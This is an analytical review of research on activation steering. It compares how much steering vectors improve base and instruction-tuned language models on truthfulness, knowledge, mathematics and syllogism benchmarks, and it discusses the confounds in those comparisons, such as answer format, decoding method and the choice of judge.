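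Scores in this literature depend heavily on how answers are judged. Three judge models gave Sun's unsteered answers scores of 61.1%, 50.6% and 39.4%. Llama 2-Chat scores 48.6% without steering in *Adaptive Activation Steering* but 1.75% in *REAL*, where the judge rated only about 5% of its answers informative. Comparisons between papers are therefore close to worthless, and only pairs of base and tuned models that one team scored in the same way are much use. The label "base" can also mislead. In *TruthFlow* (2025), for example, it means a chat model without steering, and all the models tested are tuned.

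### What a truthfulness score measures

A model can fail a TruthfulQA question because it lacks the fact, or because it has the fact but writes the popular error anyway. The benchmark's original results suggest that the second cause is common, since larger models, which generally have more factual knowledge, gave less truthful answers. The result from Sun's fact-checker prompt also suggests this. The prompt added 19 points but contained no answers, so most of the gain must have come from information the model already had, unless the judge scored its new style more leniently.

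Steering can also raise the score by making a model more willing to decline to answer. Dividing the combined score by the share of truthful answers gives the share of truthful answers that were informative. In the adaptive steering experiments, that share fell from 96% to 73% for LLaMA-7B. Its truthfulness rose by 34 points, but many of the newly truthful answers were uninformative. For Llama 2-Chat, by contrast, the informative share rose from 79% to 89%. About half of its 16.9-point gain came from answering more of the questions, and the rest from answering more truthfully.

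According to *Adaptive Activation Steering*, steering made answers such as "I have no comment" so common in LLaMA models with more than 7 billion parameters that the method no longer worked well. Putting examples in the prompt reduced the problem. Steering doesn't always have this effect. A newer method in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) raised Llama-3-8B's combined score by about 17% while keeping more than 96% of its answers informative.

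Steering can make a heavily tuned model much more willing to state what it believes. The LessWrong post *Restoring model alignment via honesty activation steering* reports that one honesty vector raised Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. MASK establishes what a model believes, then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure to lie. A higher score means the model more often states what it already believes, which requires no new knowledge.

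TruthfulQA is therefore a good test of whether steering can change what a tuned model is inclined to write, but a weaker test of hidden ability. This also plausibly explains Alpaca's results. Instruction tuning taught Alpaca to answer questions directly but left it repeating misconceptions. A vector that corrects those misconceptions may well be more useful once the model already answers directly.

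### What post-training leaves in place

Steering can work on a tuned model only if the structure it relies on survives tuning. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for this structure in the base Llama-3.1-8B model, in a version with only supervised fine-tuning, and in the fully post-trained Instruct version.

They first tested where the models store facts. They gave a model a true statement, such as one placing Paris in France, and a false one that differed only in the city. Then they ran the false statement again, replacing one activation with the corresponding one from the true statement, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". They repeated this for every layer and token to map where the information matters. The maps for the base and Instruct models were almost identical, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.998 across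 seven sets of statements.

Activations copied from the base model nearly always worked in the tuned models, but those copied from the tuned models often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations of facts and added new ones. The matching maps therefore show only that the base and tuned models process these simple facts in the same places, not that they have the same knowledge.

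Next, the team extracted a truthfulness direction from each model as a difference of means and used it to try to flip the model's true-or-false answers. They scored each intervention by how much of the possible change in the "TRUE" and "FALSE" probabilities it achieved, with 1 being a complete reversal. When each model was steered with its own direction, the average score across six sets of statements was 0.74 for the base model, 0.80 for the supervised version and 0.76 for the Instruct version. Steering the tuned models with the base model's direction instead changed the score by no more than 0.04 on any set.

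| Statements about | Base model, own direction | Instruct model, own direction | Instruct model, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish–English translations | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Post-training did not make the model harder to steer along this direction, which counts against one possible reason for expecting smaller gains. The result doesn't extend to all steering, since tuned models respond weakly to some concept vectors. The experiment also didn't test whether steering makes a model more accurate, and the vector flips true verdicts to false as readily as false ones to true.

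Not every direction from the base model still works in the tuned model. The Instruct model's own refusal direction made it refuse all of the harmless requests tested, while the base model's refusal direction made it refuse only 8%. Post-training had changed how the model represents refusal far more than how it represents truth. A vector extracted from the base model may therefore be a fair test of how a tuned model responds to some concepts but not others.

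### Tests of general knowledge

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects, is closer to a knowledge test. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA directions to LLaMA-7B and raised its MMLU score from 35.7% to 40.2%. Adaptive steering raised the same model from 35.0% to 36.9%. Both teams ran MMLU only on the base model, so neither result can be compared with a tuned version. Guessing gives 25% on four-option questions, so LLaMA-7B was not far above chance, and some of the improvement could have come from handling the questions better rather than from recalling more.

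Newer studies mostly use MMLU to check that steering for some other purpose hasn't damaged the model. In *TopoSteer* (2026), steering Llama and Qwen models towards a conscientious personality changed their scores by less than 2 points. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered the tuned Llama-3.3-70B towards honesty. The gentlest method kept the model's MMLU score within about 3 points of its unsteered score, while another lowered it by 16 points because it also strongly steered the model on ordinary text that needed no correction. So honesty steering can greatly change whether this model states its beliefs, as the MASK result showed, without improving its MMLU score.

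None of these vectors was designed to produce correct exam answers, so the flat scores can't show that the tuned models had no knowledge left to elicit. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) measured MMLU under steering on seven tuned and four base models, but again only to check for damage. The study left out the three largest base models because of the compute required, and noted that base models follow instructions too erratically for MMLU to be a very informative test of them. A knowledge test on paired base and tuned models would need to distinguish wrong answers caused by erratic instruction-following from those caused by lack of knowledge.

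## Reasoning tests on base and tuned models

On mathematics tests, steering can raise a base model's score from almost zero to a respectable level. Tuned models usually gain fewer points, as we would expect if post-training leaves less room for improvement. However, part of the base model's gain comes from putting its answers in the format the grader requires, and on harder problems one tuned model gained more than its base model.

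### Training one vector per layer

Sinii and colleagues worked with the base model Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They call both "base models" because each was the starting point for further training. They froze all the weights and trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning on boxed answers. The model adds the same vectors at every token of every problem.

The training weights each solution by its reward minus the average reward for that problem. If 4 of 16 solutions are right, the average is 0.25, so each right solution gets a weight of +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are wrong, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

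This makes it hard to train a model that almost never succeeds. With a success rate of 1%, 16 attempts include at least one success about 15% of the time, and 128 attempts about 72% of the time. The team gave the base model 128 attempts per problem and the tuned model 16, so the two runs differed in the number of attempts as well as the starting model.

The problems came from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and MATH, a harder set of competition-style problems. The team tested each model on 500 problems from each set and averaged over eight solutions per problem. They also ran the same reinforcement learning with all the weights free to change, and the last column of the table shows those results.

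| Trained on → tested on | Model | Without steering | With steering | Points gained | Share of remaining error removed | All weights trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K → GSM8K | Base | 1.08% | 70.36% | 69.3 | 70% | 76.49% |
| GSM8K → GSM8K | Instruct | 66.03% | 87.22% | 21.2 | 62% | 87.22% |
| MATH → MATH | Base | 0.76% | 22.05% | 21.3 | 21% | 27.39% |
| MATH → MATH | Instruct | 32.51% | 50.81% | 18.3 | 27% | 52.39% |
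| MATH → GSM8K | Base | 1.08% | 45.24% | 44.2 | 45% | 52.12% |
| MATH → GSM8K | Instruct | 66.03% | 84.02% | 18.0 | 53% | 85.03% |
| GSM8K → MATH | Base | 0.76% | 22.81% | 22.1 | 22% | 16.86% |
| GSM8K → MATH | Instruct | 32.51% | 48.51% | 16.0 | 24% | 46.65% |

Steering raises the base model's score by more points than the tuned model's in every comparison, but it removes a larger share of the base model's errors than of the tuned model's only when both training and testing use GSM8K. The tuned model always scores higher after steering. On MATH, the steered base model (22.05%) scores below the unsteered tuned model (32.51%).

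The formula G = r(C − P) allows a stricter test of the argument with these numbers. If tuning had changed only P, the ordinary score, both benchmarks should give plausible values for r and C. On GSM8K, P rose by 65 points and the gain fell by 48, so r would be about 0.74 and C about 95%, which are plausible. On MATH, P rose by almost 32 points but the gain fell by only 3, so r would be about 0.09 and C about 227%, which is impossible for a score. More generally, if C and r stay fixed, a model with a higher starting score must remove a smaller share of its remaining errors. The tuned model removed a larger share in three of the four comparisons, although the difference between 24% and 22% is too small to be strong evidence. So on MATH at least, tuning seems to have raised the ceiling (C), the responsiveness (r) or both.

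Training all the base model's weights raised its MATH score only to 27.39%, so the simple form of the vectors is not the main reason it did so badly. Part of the reason may be that it got too few right answers to learn from when training on MATH. That would explain why vectors trained on the easier GSM8K problems did slightly better on MATH than vectors trained on MATH itself, which is otherwise odd. The base model's true ceiling on MATH could therefore be well above 22%.

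### Missing answers and missing formats

A base model that scores near 1% on grade-school problems may be able to solve more than 1% of them. If a model reaches the right answer in 40% of its attempts but puts only one in 40 of those answers in a box, it scores 1%. A vector that only made it box every answer would raise the score to 40% without improving its reasoning.

Those 39 points are technically headroom, since the weights haven't changed. But they are weak evidence of hidden ability, because a prompt with a few worked examples might raise the score just as much. A fairer starting score for a base model would be the one it gets with such a prompt.

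*Small Vectors, Big Effects*, a follow-up by the same team, shows how much a small change in presentation can raise scores. The team trained a single vector at the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba with extra mathematical pretraining. No later layer processes this vector, so it can only make some output tokens more probable and others less so. It still raised the model's average score from 14.3% to 29.4% on six sets of mathematics problems, mostly from competitions. Training vectors at every layer raised the average to 42.9%.

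The last-layer vector had its largest effect on the first token of the answer, where it made "To" more likely, as in "To solve this problem". The team removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the last-layer vector and more than a third of the gain from steering every layer. The latter share is close to the 35% that Zhang and colleagues recovered by making a base model begin with "Alright". The word "To" contains no mathematics, so it must lead the model to write a kind of text in which it already does mathematics better.

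In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector favoured "Step" but raised the average by only 3 points, from 11.7% to 14.7%. Steering every layer raised it to 25.8%, so the last-layer vector produced about a fifth of the full gain, compared with about half in the Qwen model. A tuned model can already begin an answer properly, which would explain the smaller share, but the models come from different families and other differences could matter too.

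Most of the tuned model's gain must therefore come from something other than its opening word. A single vector at layer 9, in the middle of the network, raised its average to 24.7%. Nobody has worked out in detail what such middle-layer vectors do. Sinii and colleagues compared their vectors for this model with the directions that represent particular output tokens. At layer 17 the closest matches included "correctness" and "confirmation", and at layer 30 they included "because", "therefore" and "however". Such words tend to go with careful reasoning, but the comparison treats each vector as if it went straight to the output, when most still have many layers to pass through.

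### More pairs on harder problems

An appendix to *Small Vectors, Big Effects* contains raw scores for three pairs of base and tuned models on the same six sets of problems. The table uses each model's own trained vectors. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct appears twice because the team tested it with two prompts. One, also used for its base model, describes a conversation and asks for the answer between special tags. The other is a chat prompt that tells the model to reason step by step and box its answer.

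| Model | Without steering | With steering | Points gained | Share of remaining error removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (base) | 0.5% | 22.7% | 22.2 | 22% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 13.4% | 23.8% | 10.4 | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | 12.0% | 36.4% | 24.4 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.8% | 38.9% | 3.1 | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 0.9% | 9.2% | 8.3 | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, base model's prompt | 3.3% | 21.8% | 18.4 | 19% |
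| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, chat prompt | 11.8% | 26.1% | 14.3 | 16% |

The Qwen pairs fit the argument very well. Steering raised the 7-billion-parameter base model to 36.4%, almost exactly the tuned version's score before steering, but added only 3 points to the tuned version. On Minerva, one of the six sets, the tuned model gained nothing. In the formula, a shared ceiling of about 39% and an r of about 0.9 would account for both gains. The smaller pair gives a similar r and a ceiling of about 25%. These ceilings apply to this kind of training, and another method might exceed them, but up to those ceilings instruction tuning and steering look like two ways to get the same improvement.

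In the Llama pair, by contrast, the tuned model gained more points than its base with either prompt, despite starting higher. No fixed C and r can produce that, so Meta's post-training must have raised at least one of them. Perhaps the Qwen base models had already seen more of the relevant material during pretraining, so tuning had less to add. The label "base" doesn't rule this out, as the Olmo 3 recipe showed, but these experiments don't test this explanation.

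The two Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rows also show that format problems can affect tuned models. Changing only the prompt raised the model's unsteered score from 3.3% to 11.8%. Testing it only with the base model's prompt would have overestimated the gain from steering by about 4 points.

### Random sampling and greedy decoding

All the unsteered scores so far come from sampling at temperature 1, where the model draws each token at random in proportion to its probability. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most probable token. Sampling is risky in a long calculation. If each token has a 1% chance of being a fatal mistake, only about 13% of 200-token solutions will avoid one.

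A trained vector can therefore raise a sampled score just by making the model's choices less random. Greedy decoding gives the same benefit without any training. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the effect is large:

| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, average of six benchmarks | Score | Gain from steering against this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered, sampled | 11.7% | 14.1 points |
| Unsteered, greedy | 21.5% | 4.3 points |
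| Steered | 25.8% | |

Switching to greedy decoding recovers 9.8 of the 14.1 points. The remaining 4.3 points are a better estimate of what steering adds for someone who already uses greedy decoding. Qwen2.5-Math-7B keeps much more of its gain, since steering still beats its greedy decoding score of 24.8% by about 18 points.

*Think small*, a conference poster by Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues, allows the Llama pair to be compared on this basis. Its unsteered averages match the greedy scores in the follow-up paper. With steering, the base model rises from 3.9% to 9.1% and the tuned model from 21.7% to 26.1%. These gains of 5.2 and 4.4 points remove between 5% and 6% of each model's errors. Steering helps the two models about equally here, even though the base model had nearly 18 more points to gain. In the sampled tests, it clearly helped the tuned model more.

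The poster's scores also help to separate the effect of answer format from that of random sampling. Greedy decoding doubles the unsteered score of the Qwen2.5-7B base model, from about 12% to 24%, which halves its gain from steering. The smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B base model scores only 0.3% with greedy decoding, so random sampling doesn't explain its near-zero start. Either it can't solve the problems or it doesn't produce answers the grader can recognise, and its jump to about 23% with steering points mainly to the second.

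### Moving vectors between base and tuned models

If the same change in activations improves reasoning in base and tuned models, vectors trained on one should help the other. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* tested this by swapping vectors between the base and tuned models in each pair. In the table, a share of 1 means the swapped vectors worked as well as the model's own.

| Pair | Base model's vectors in the tuned model | Tuned model's vectors in the base model |
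|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.94 (9.8 points) | 0.38 (8.5 points) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.55 (1.7 points) | 0.36 (8.7 points) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.74 (13.7 points) | 0.28 (2.3 points) |

Vectors from a base model keep 0.55 to 0.94 of the gain when applied to its tuned version, while vectors from the tuned version keep only 0.28 to 0.38 when applied to the base model. This difference would make sense if a base model needs help with both answer format and reasoning. Its vectors would supply both, and the tuned model could use the help with reasoning. Vectors from a tuned model, which doesn't need help with format, would not supply it, so the base model would still produce answers that the grader can't read. Du and colleagues found a similar imbalance with facts, where activations from a base model worked in the tuned models, but activations from the tuned models often failed in the base model.

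The shares need careful interpretation because they depend on how much each model gains from its own vectors. The 0.55 share for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is a gain of only 1.7 points. In the same pair, the tuned model's vectors raised the base model's score by 8.7 points, although the share was lower.

The Llama result also depends on the prompt. The 0.74 comes from testing the tuned model with its base model's prompt, which suits it badly. With the chat prompt, the base model's vectors changed its score from 11.8% to 11.7%, so the benefit disappeared. The vectors may have helped the tuned model handle an unfamiliar prompt, which would have little to do with mathematical reasoning. Or they may improve reasoning, but only when the prompt puts the activations in the right region. Either way, transfer on one prompt is weak evidence that the two models share a direction for reasoning.

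Extracted vectors don't always transfer between tuned models either. In *Static Unit-Scale Bias Steering Transfers Poorly to a Reasoning-Distilled LLM*, Liu and Sreedhar built a set of 470 items on cognitive biases such as the conjunction fallacy. They found that a direction that controls these biases in an instruction-tuned model transfers poorly to a sibling distilled from a reasoning model.

### A small test with an extracted vector

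All the mathematics results above used trained vectors. *Run-time Steering Can Surpass Post-Training*, a 2025 LessWrong post, tested an extracted vector on Llama-3.2-1B and its tuned version. The vector was the mean activation on reasoning tasks minus the mean on tasks that rely on memory, and it was added while the model answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

According to the post, steering the model at layer 6, the best layer, beat the tuned version of the same model and came close to the 23% scored by a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. If so, one vector raised this model's score more than instruction tuning, which added only about 3%.

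The result is too preliminary to be strong evidence. The author did not test random vectors, so it is unclear whether the gain depends on the vector's direction or whether any disturbance of the right size would produce it. The post also reports the most effective of several layers, and when scores are this low, the best of several attempts can easily look like an improvement by chance. The author lists the missing controls and says that a similar gain from random vectors would count against the finding.

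### Syllogisms in tuned models

Extracted vectors have been tested more carefully on syllogisms, although only on tuned models. A syllogism has two premises and a conclusion, and the model must judge whether the conclusion follows. Models tend to accept a conclusion because it is believable. For example, "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" is invalid, although its conclusion is true.

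In *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce this bias in eight models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. All eight were already instruction-tuned, and the "base model" column in the results refers to the models without steering. The team ran each model on 2,400 labelled syllogisms and subtracted the mean activation on those it got wrong from the mean on those it got right. They added the resulting vector about three quarters of the way through the network.

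| Tuned model | Accuracy without steering | Accuracy with steering | Bias without steering | Bias with steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.2% | 73.6% | 44.0 | 6.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 85.1% | 30.8 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 85.0% | 83.3% | 8.5 | 1.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 88.9% | 89.9% | 5.4 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8% | no improvement | 17.5 | no improvement |

The bias score averages differences in accuracy between kinds of syllogism, such as believable and unbelievable ones, so lower is better. The smallest Llama model made 37% fewer errors, a substantial gain for a tuned model. Gemma became less biased and slightly less accurate.

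The team chose the steering strength using the ratio of accuracy to bias, which can improve even when accuracy falls. When the prompt included four worked examples, steering cut Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 40.6% to 30.7% and still counted as a small success by this measure. The accuracy column is therefore the relevant one for capability.

A fixed vector didn't help the 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models. Steering in one direction made them more accurate on valid arguments, and steering in the other made them more accurate on invalid ones. A method called K-CAST instead chooses the direction for each syllogism. It finds the labelled training examples whose activations are most similar to those for the new syllogism. If most of those examples are valid, it steers towards higher accuracy on valid arguments, and otherwise in the opposite direction. This raised the Llama model's accuracy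 from 77.8% to 92.6%.

K-CAST classifies the argument as probably valid or invalid before it steers, so part of the task is done outside the model. But it does this using the model's own activations, which must contain information about validity that the model did not use in its written answers. This resembles the gap Li and colleagues found between "knowing" and "telling". The tuned model had room to improve, but the improvement required a classifier with labelled examples.

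In a later paper, *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Maraia, Valentino and colleagues (2026) paired each syllogism with an abstract version that replaced its nouns with letters, as in "All X need Y". For each of five or six layers, they trained a small network to predict, from the activation for the ordinary version, the activation that a correctly answered abstract version would produce. They then blended the prediction into the model's activations.

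The study tested six tuned models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and again calls the unsteered versions "base models". Its main score is accuracy multiplied by one minus the belief bias. Belief bias is the gap in accuracy between syllogisms where logic agrees with common belief and those where it doesn't, so a model with 80% accuracy and a 30-point gap would score 56%. Steering raised the average score from 58.1% to 97.0%. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's plain accuracy rose 15.2 points to about 96%.

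Asking the models to reason step by step was much less effective than steering. On the same bias-adjusted score, it took Gemma-2-9B from 51.8% to 69.9%, compared with 98.0% for steering, and it barely helped Mistral-7B. An evaluator who relied on this standard prompting method would therefore have substantially underestimated what a tuned model could do.

But the small networks may have contributed some of that performance. Without steering, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged only 83.3% of the abstract syllogisms correctly. If steering had only made it treat ordinary syllogisms as abstract ones, its accuracy should have stopped near that figure instead of reaching 96%. Maraia and colleagues attribute the difference to reduced noise. Alternatively, the networks may have learned to recognise validity themselves, since their training used the correct labels to separate valid from invalid arguments.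 Each network has several million trainable numbers, far more than a steering vector.

The vectors and networks used on syllogisms did not improve reasoning in general. Valentino and colleagues tried their syllogism vectors on PrOntoQA, a test of longer chains of deduction. The small Llama model improved from 49.6% to 53.6% and Qwen 2.5 7B from 53.6% to 56.4%, but Gemma 2 9B fell from 62.2% to 52.2%. None of the three improved on a second logic test. Maraia and colleagues found that their method lowered scores on MMLU-style exams, more in factual subjects than in formal ones.

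### Steering with an outside logic engine

The largest gains on deduction come from a system that does most of the deduction outside the language model. Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, applied it to the base models Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. It works in three steps:

1. A sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks activations into features people can often interpret, detects which concepts are active as the model reads the problem.
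2. A logic engine takes those concepts as facts and applies the problem's rules to them until no new conclusions follow.
3. The system steers the model towards the conclusions by adding the corresponding features to its activations.

Suppose the rules are that every cat is a mammal and every mammal is an animal, and the question is whether Tom, a cat, is an animal. The system detects from the model's activations that the problem is about a cat. The engine derives "mammal" and then "animal", and the model only has to express the result.

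| Model | PrOntoQA, 1 step | 3 steps | 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (base) | 51.0% | 50.8% | 50.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B with ActivationReasoning | 95.0% | 95.6% | 95.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B (tuned) | 96.2% | 66.7% | 62.1% |
| GPT-4o (tuned) | 97.3% | 74.4% | 66.4% |

The unsteered base model scores at about chance. With the system, it does equally well on one-step and five-step chains, while much larger tuned models get worse as the chains grow longer. We would expect this if the engine does the deduction, because software that applies rules exactly makes no more mistakes on the fifth step than on the first. The remaining errors probably come from detecting concepts or from turning the conclusion into an answer.

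The system adds computation to the model instead of eliciting an existing ability to reason, so the 45-point gain does not show that the base model had 45 points of headroom. The comparison with the 70-billion-parameter model does not isolate the effect of tuning, because that model also differs from the steered one in size.

The system does draw out the model's recognition of concepts. Helff and colleagues tested this by asking the model to name a country from a description of a train whose cars have the colours of that country's flag. A harder version replaced colour words with comparisons such as "colored like a tomato". The system raised Gemma-2-9B from 25.7% to 86.0% on that version. The rules linking colours to countries came from outside the model, but the information that tomatoes are red had to come from the model's own activations. Even here, the gain combines the model's knowledge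 with the engine's matching of colours to flags, so it doesn't measure either alone.

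## Rebuilding tuned behaviour by steering the base model

Another way to test the argument is to steer a base model, without changing its weights, until it behaves like its post-trained version. If this works, the base model probably had the ability already, and post-training has used up that part of the headroom for steering. For example, if a base model scores 20, its post-trained version scores 80, and steering raises the base model to 65, then steering has reproduced 45 of the 60 points that training added, or 75%.

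That would be good evidence for premise 1, that post-training mostly draws out existing ability, but it would not show how much steering could add to the post-trained model, whose ceiling might be 81 or 95.

### Steering a base model with help from a reasoning model

Venhoff and colleagues made the most thorough attempt at this, in a paper for the 2026 edition of ICML, a machine-learning conference. They took nine reasoning models and the base models behind them, and steered each base model with help from its reasoning model. The method has three steps:

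1. Sort the reasoning model's steps into categories. The team collected about 430,000 sentences of reasoning, averaged the model's activations over each sentence and trained a sparse autoencoder on the averages. Such autoencoders usually have more features than an activation has numbers. The team allowed only 5 to 50, with three active at a time, so each feature had to cover a broad kind of step. Another language model read typical sentences and named the categories, for example "Arithmetic Computation" or "Problem Decomposition".
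2. Train one vector per category. The base model reads solutions written by the reasoning model, and the team marks every token that the base model would not have chosen itself. Training adjusts the vectors to make those tokens more probable. It also trains a small network that sets the steering strength each time.
3. Steer the base model as it writes. The reasoning model reads along, and its activations indicate which kind of step should come next. The program then adds the matching vector to the base model's activations.

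For example, if the base model has worked out that a is 11 and b is 9, the reasoning model's activations may indicate that a calculation comes next. The vector pushes the base model to calculate, but the base model has to multiply 11 by 9 itself.

The categories seem consistent across training runs. When the team trained one of the autoencoders five times from different random starts, on average 93% of the features matched between runs.

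### Reinforcement-trained and distilled models

The main measure is the share of the gap recovered, which is the number of points steering adds to the base model's score divided by the reasoning model's lead over the base model. By this measure, as noted earlier, steering recovered about 76% of the gap for models trained by reinforcement learning and 11% for distilled ones. The tests were GSM8K and two sets of problems from MATH, including MATH500, a standard selection of 500.

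The reinforcement-trained group consists of four sizes of Open-Reasoner-Zero, a family of reasoning models built from Qwen2.5 base models. The distilled group consists of four models trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The ninth model, QwQ-32B, had both supervised training and reinforcement learning, so it belongs to neither group. The table shows how many tokens the team steered on MATH500 and which kinds of step they steered towards most often.

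| Base model → reasoning model | Training | Tokens steered | Most common steps (share of steered tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B → Open-Reasoner-Zero-0.5B | Reinforcement | 5.9% | Algebraic manipulation (36%), declaring an answer (28%) |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B → Open-Reasoner-Zero-1.5B | Reinforcement | 4.9% | Substitution and computation (19%), explaining functions (17%) |
| Qwen2.5-7B → Open-Reasoner-Zero-7B | Reinforcement | 5.9% | Stepwise analysis (29%), calculation (25%) |
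| Qwen2.5-32B → Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Reinforcement | 12.2% | Calculation (37%), numeric steps (12%) |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | 12.0% | Self-prompts (23%), numeric computation (18%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 12.5% | Restating the question (23%), calculation (19%) |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-14B | Distillation | 12.9% | Restating the problem (82%), self-monitoring phrases (17%) |
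| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 23.4% | Evaluating expressions (41%), framing the problem (22%) |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | Both | 22.7% | Arithmetic (27%), self-checks (18%) |

In one example, Qwen2.5-32B gets a problem wrong on its own but right when steered with vectors from Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B. The problem is to find the largest possible value of |a| + |b| + |c| if ax² + bx + c stays between −1 and 1 for every x from 0 to 1. With about 12% of its tokens steered, the model first gets 1, writes that this looks too low, returns to the constraints and tries a = 8, b = −8 and c = 1. These values give the correct answer, 17, although the model never proves that this is the maximum. The vectors used were for steps such as calculating and breaking the problem down. None was specifically for checking an answer, so the base model seems to have supplied that step itself.

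Lighter steering doesn't explain the distilled models' low figure, since on MATH500 the team steered about 15% of tokens on average for the distilled group and 7% for the reinforcement-trained group. Better base models in the reinforcement-trained group are also an unlikely explanation, since seven of the eight base models in the two groups come from the Qwen2.5 family, and Qwen2.5-32B appears in both.

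One explanation is that distillation added abilities the base models lacked. This would fit the many-attempts tests by Yue and colleagues, in which a distilled model beat its base at every number of attempts. The other explanation is that the base models had the abilities but the vectors failed to bring them out. For R1-Distill-14B, 82% of the steering on MATH500 pushed the base model to restate the problem, which does little to solve it. The team also cut off the training solutions at 2,048 tokens. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 often reason for longer, so the vectors may mostly reflect the openings of solutions.

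Wang, Ma and Xu argue in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought in Base LLMs via Gradient-Based Representation Optimization* that this whole type of steering is too rigid to bring out a base model's reasoning reliably. The 11% is therefore better evidence of what these vectors can do than of what the base models can do.

The 76% also has limited relevance to instruction tuning, because the Open-Reasoner-Zero models went through reinforcement learning without a supervised stage. A typical instruction-tuned model is trained more like the distilled models, where steering recovered little.

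### How the figures changed after October 2025

Venhoff and colleagues posted a first version of the paper in October 2025, with the headline result that steering recovered up to 91% of the gap. That was the best of ten results, from five pairs of models on two tests. The MATH500 scores from that version were:

| Base model → reasoning model | Base | Base with steering | Reasoning model | Gap recovered |
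|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B → R1-Distill-1.5B | 66.2% | 68.4% | 78.6% | 18% |
| Llama-3.1-8B → R1-Distill-8B | 27.8% | 29.6% | 79.8% | 3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B → R1-Distill-14B | 59.1% | 74.6% | 85.7% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → R1-Distill-32B | 59.4% | 74.6% | 86.0% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5-32B → QwQ-32B | 63.4% | 84.4% | 86.4% | 91% |

The four distilled models averaged 34% here, three times the later figure. The 91% came from QwQ-32B, which the team described at the time as trained directly by reinforcement learning. It was the only such model in the study, so the conclusion about reinforcement learning was based on a single pair. The 2026 version moved QwQ-32B to the mixed category and added the four Open-Reasoner-Zero models, so the conclusion is now much better supported.

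The method also changed. In October, the program tried several steering strengths at each step and kept the resulting token to which the reasoning model gave the highest probability, so the reasoning model helped determine the base model's output. In 2026, the small network set the strength from the base model's own activations. This change may partly explain why the distilled models' figure fell, but the team also changed the training questions and the prompt, so it's hard to say how much each change contributed.

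The new prompt gives the base model only the question and a space for the answer, while the reasoning models are still told to reason step by step. The team kept the base model's prompt bare so that any reasoning would come from the vectors. But telling the base model to reason step by step might have closed some of the gap without steering, and the 76% credited to the vectors would include that part. Formatting should matter less than it did for the vectors trained by reinforcement learning, because a language model graded the answers and its verdicts agreed closely with a person's.

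Small gaps also make the percentages unreliable. On GSM8K in October, steering recovered 82% of the gap for R1-Distill-32B, but that was 1.8 points out of 2.2. The smallest base model beat its reasoning model by 3 points on that test, so there was no gap to recover.

### What the reasoning model contributes

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* attributes much of the benefit of training to better timing. In the October version, the team tested this on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B. Besides the category vectors, that version used one general vector, trained on random samples of the reasoning model's text to capture overall habits such as writing in the first person. The team removed or scrambled parts of the system and measured how well it still performed.

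| Steering applied to Qwen2.5-32B | MATH500 score |
|---|---|
| None | 63.4% |
| General vector only | 76.8% |
| General vector, with random vectors in place of the category vectors | 77.2% |
| General vector, with categories chosen at random | 77.8% |
| Full system | 84.4% |

The general vector alone produced 13.4 of the 21 points gained, or nearly two thirds. Adding the category vectors at random moments added only one more point, or five problems out of 500. Choosing the right category at each moment added a further 6.6 points. Timing mattered, but most of the gain in this pair came from a constant push towards writing like a reasoning model. This resembles the large gains from making a model begin with "To" or "Alright".

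The timing of the steering comes from a model that can solve most of these problems itself. Venhoff and colleagues argue that 15 vectors hold too little information to supply the right tokens for hundreds of different problems. That is true of the vectors, but the sequence in which the program applies them can hold much more. Each choice among 15 categories can carry up to 3.9 bits. A 500-token solution with 12% of its tokens steered involves 60 choices, which can carry up to about 230 bits, while a three-digit answer needs only 10.

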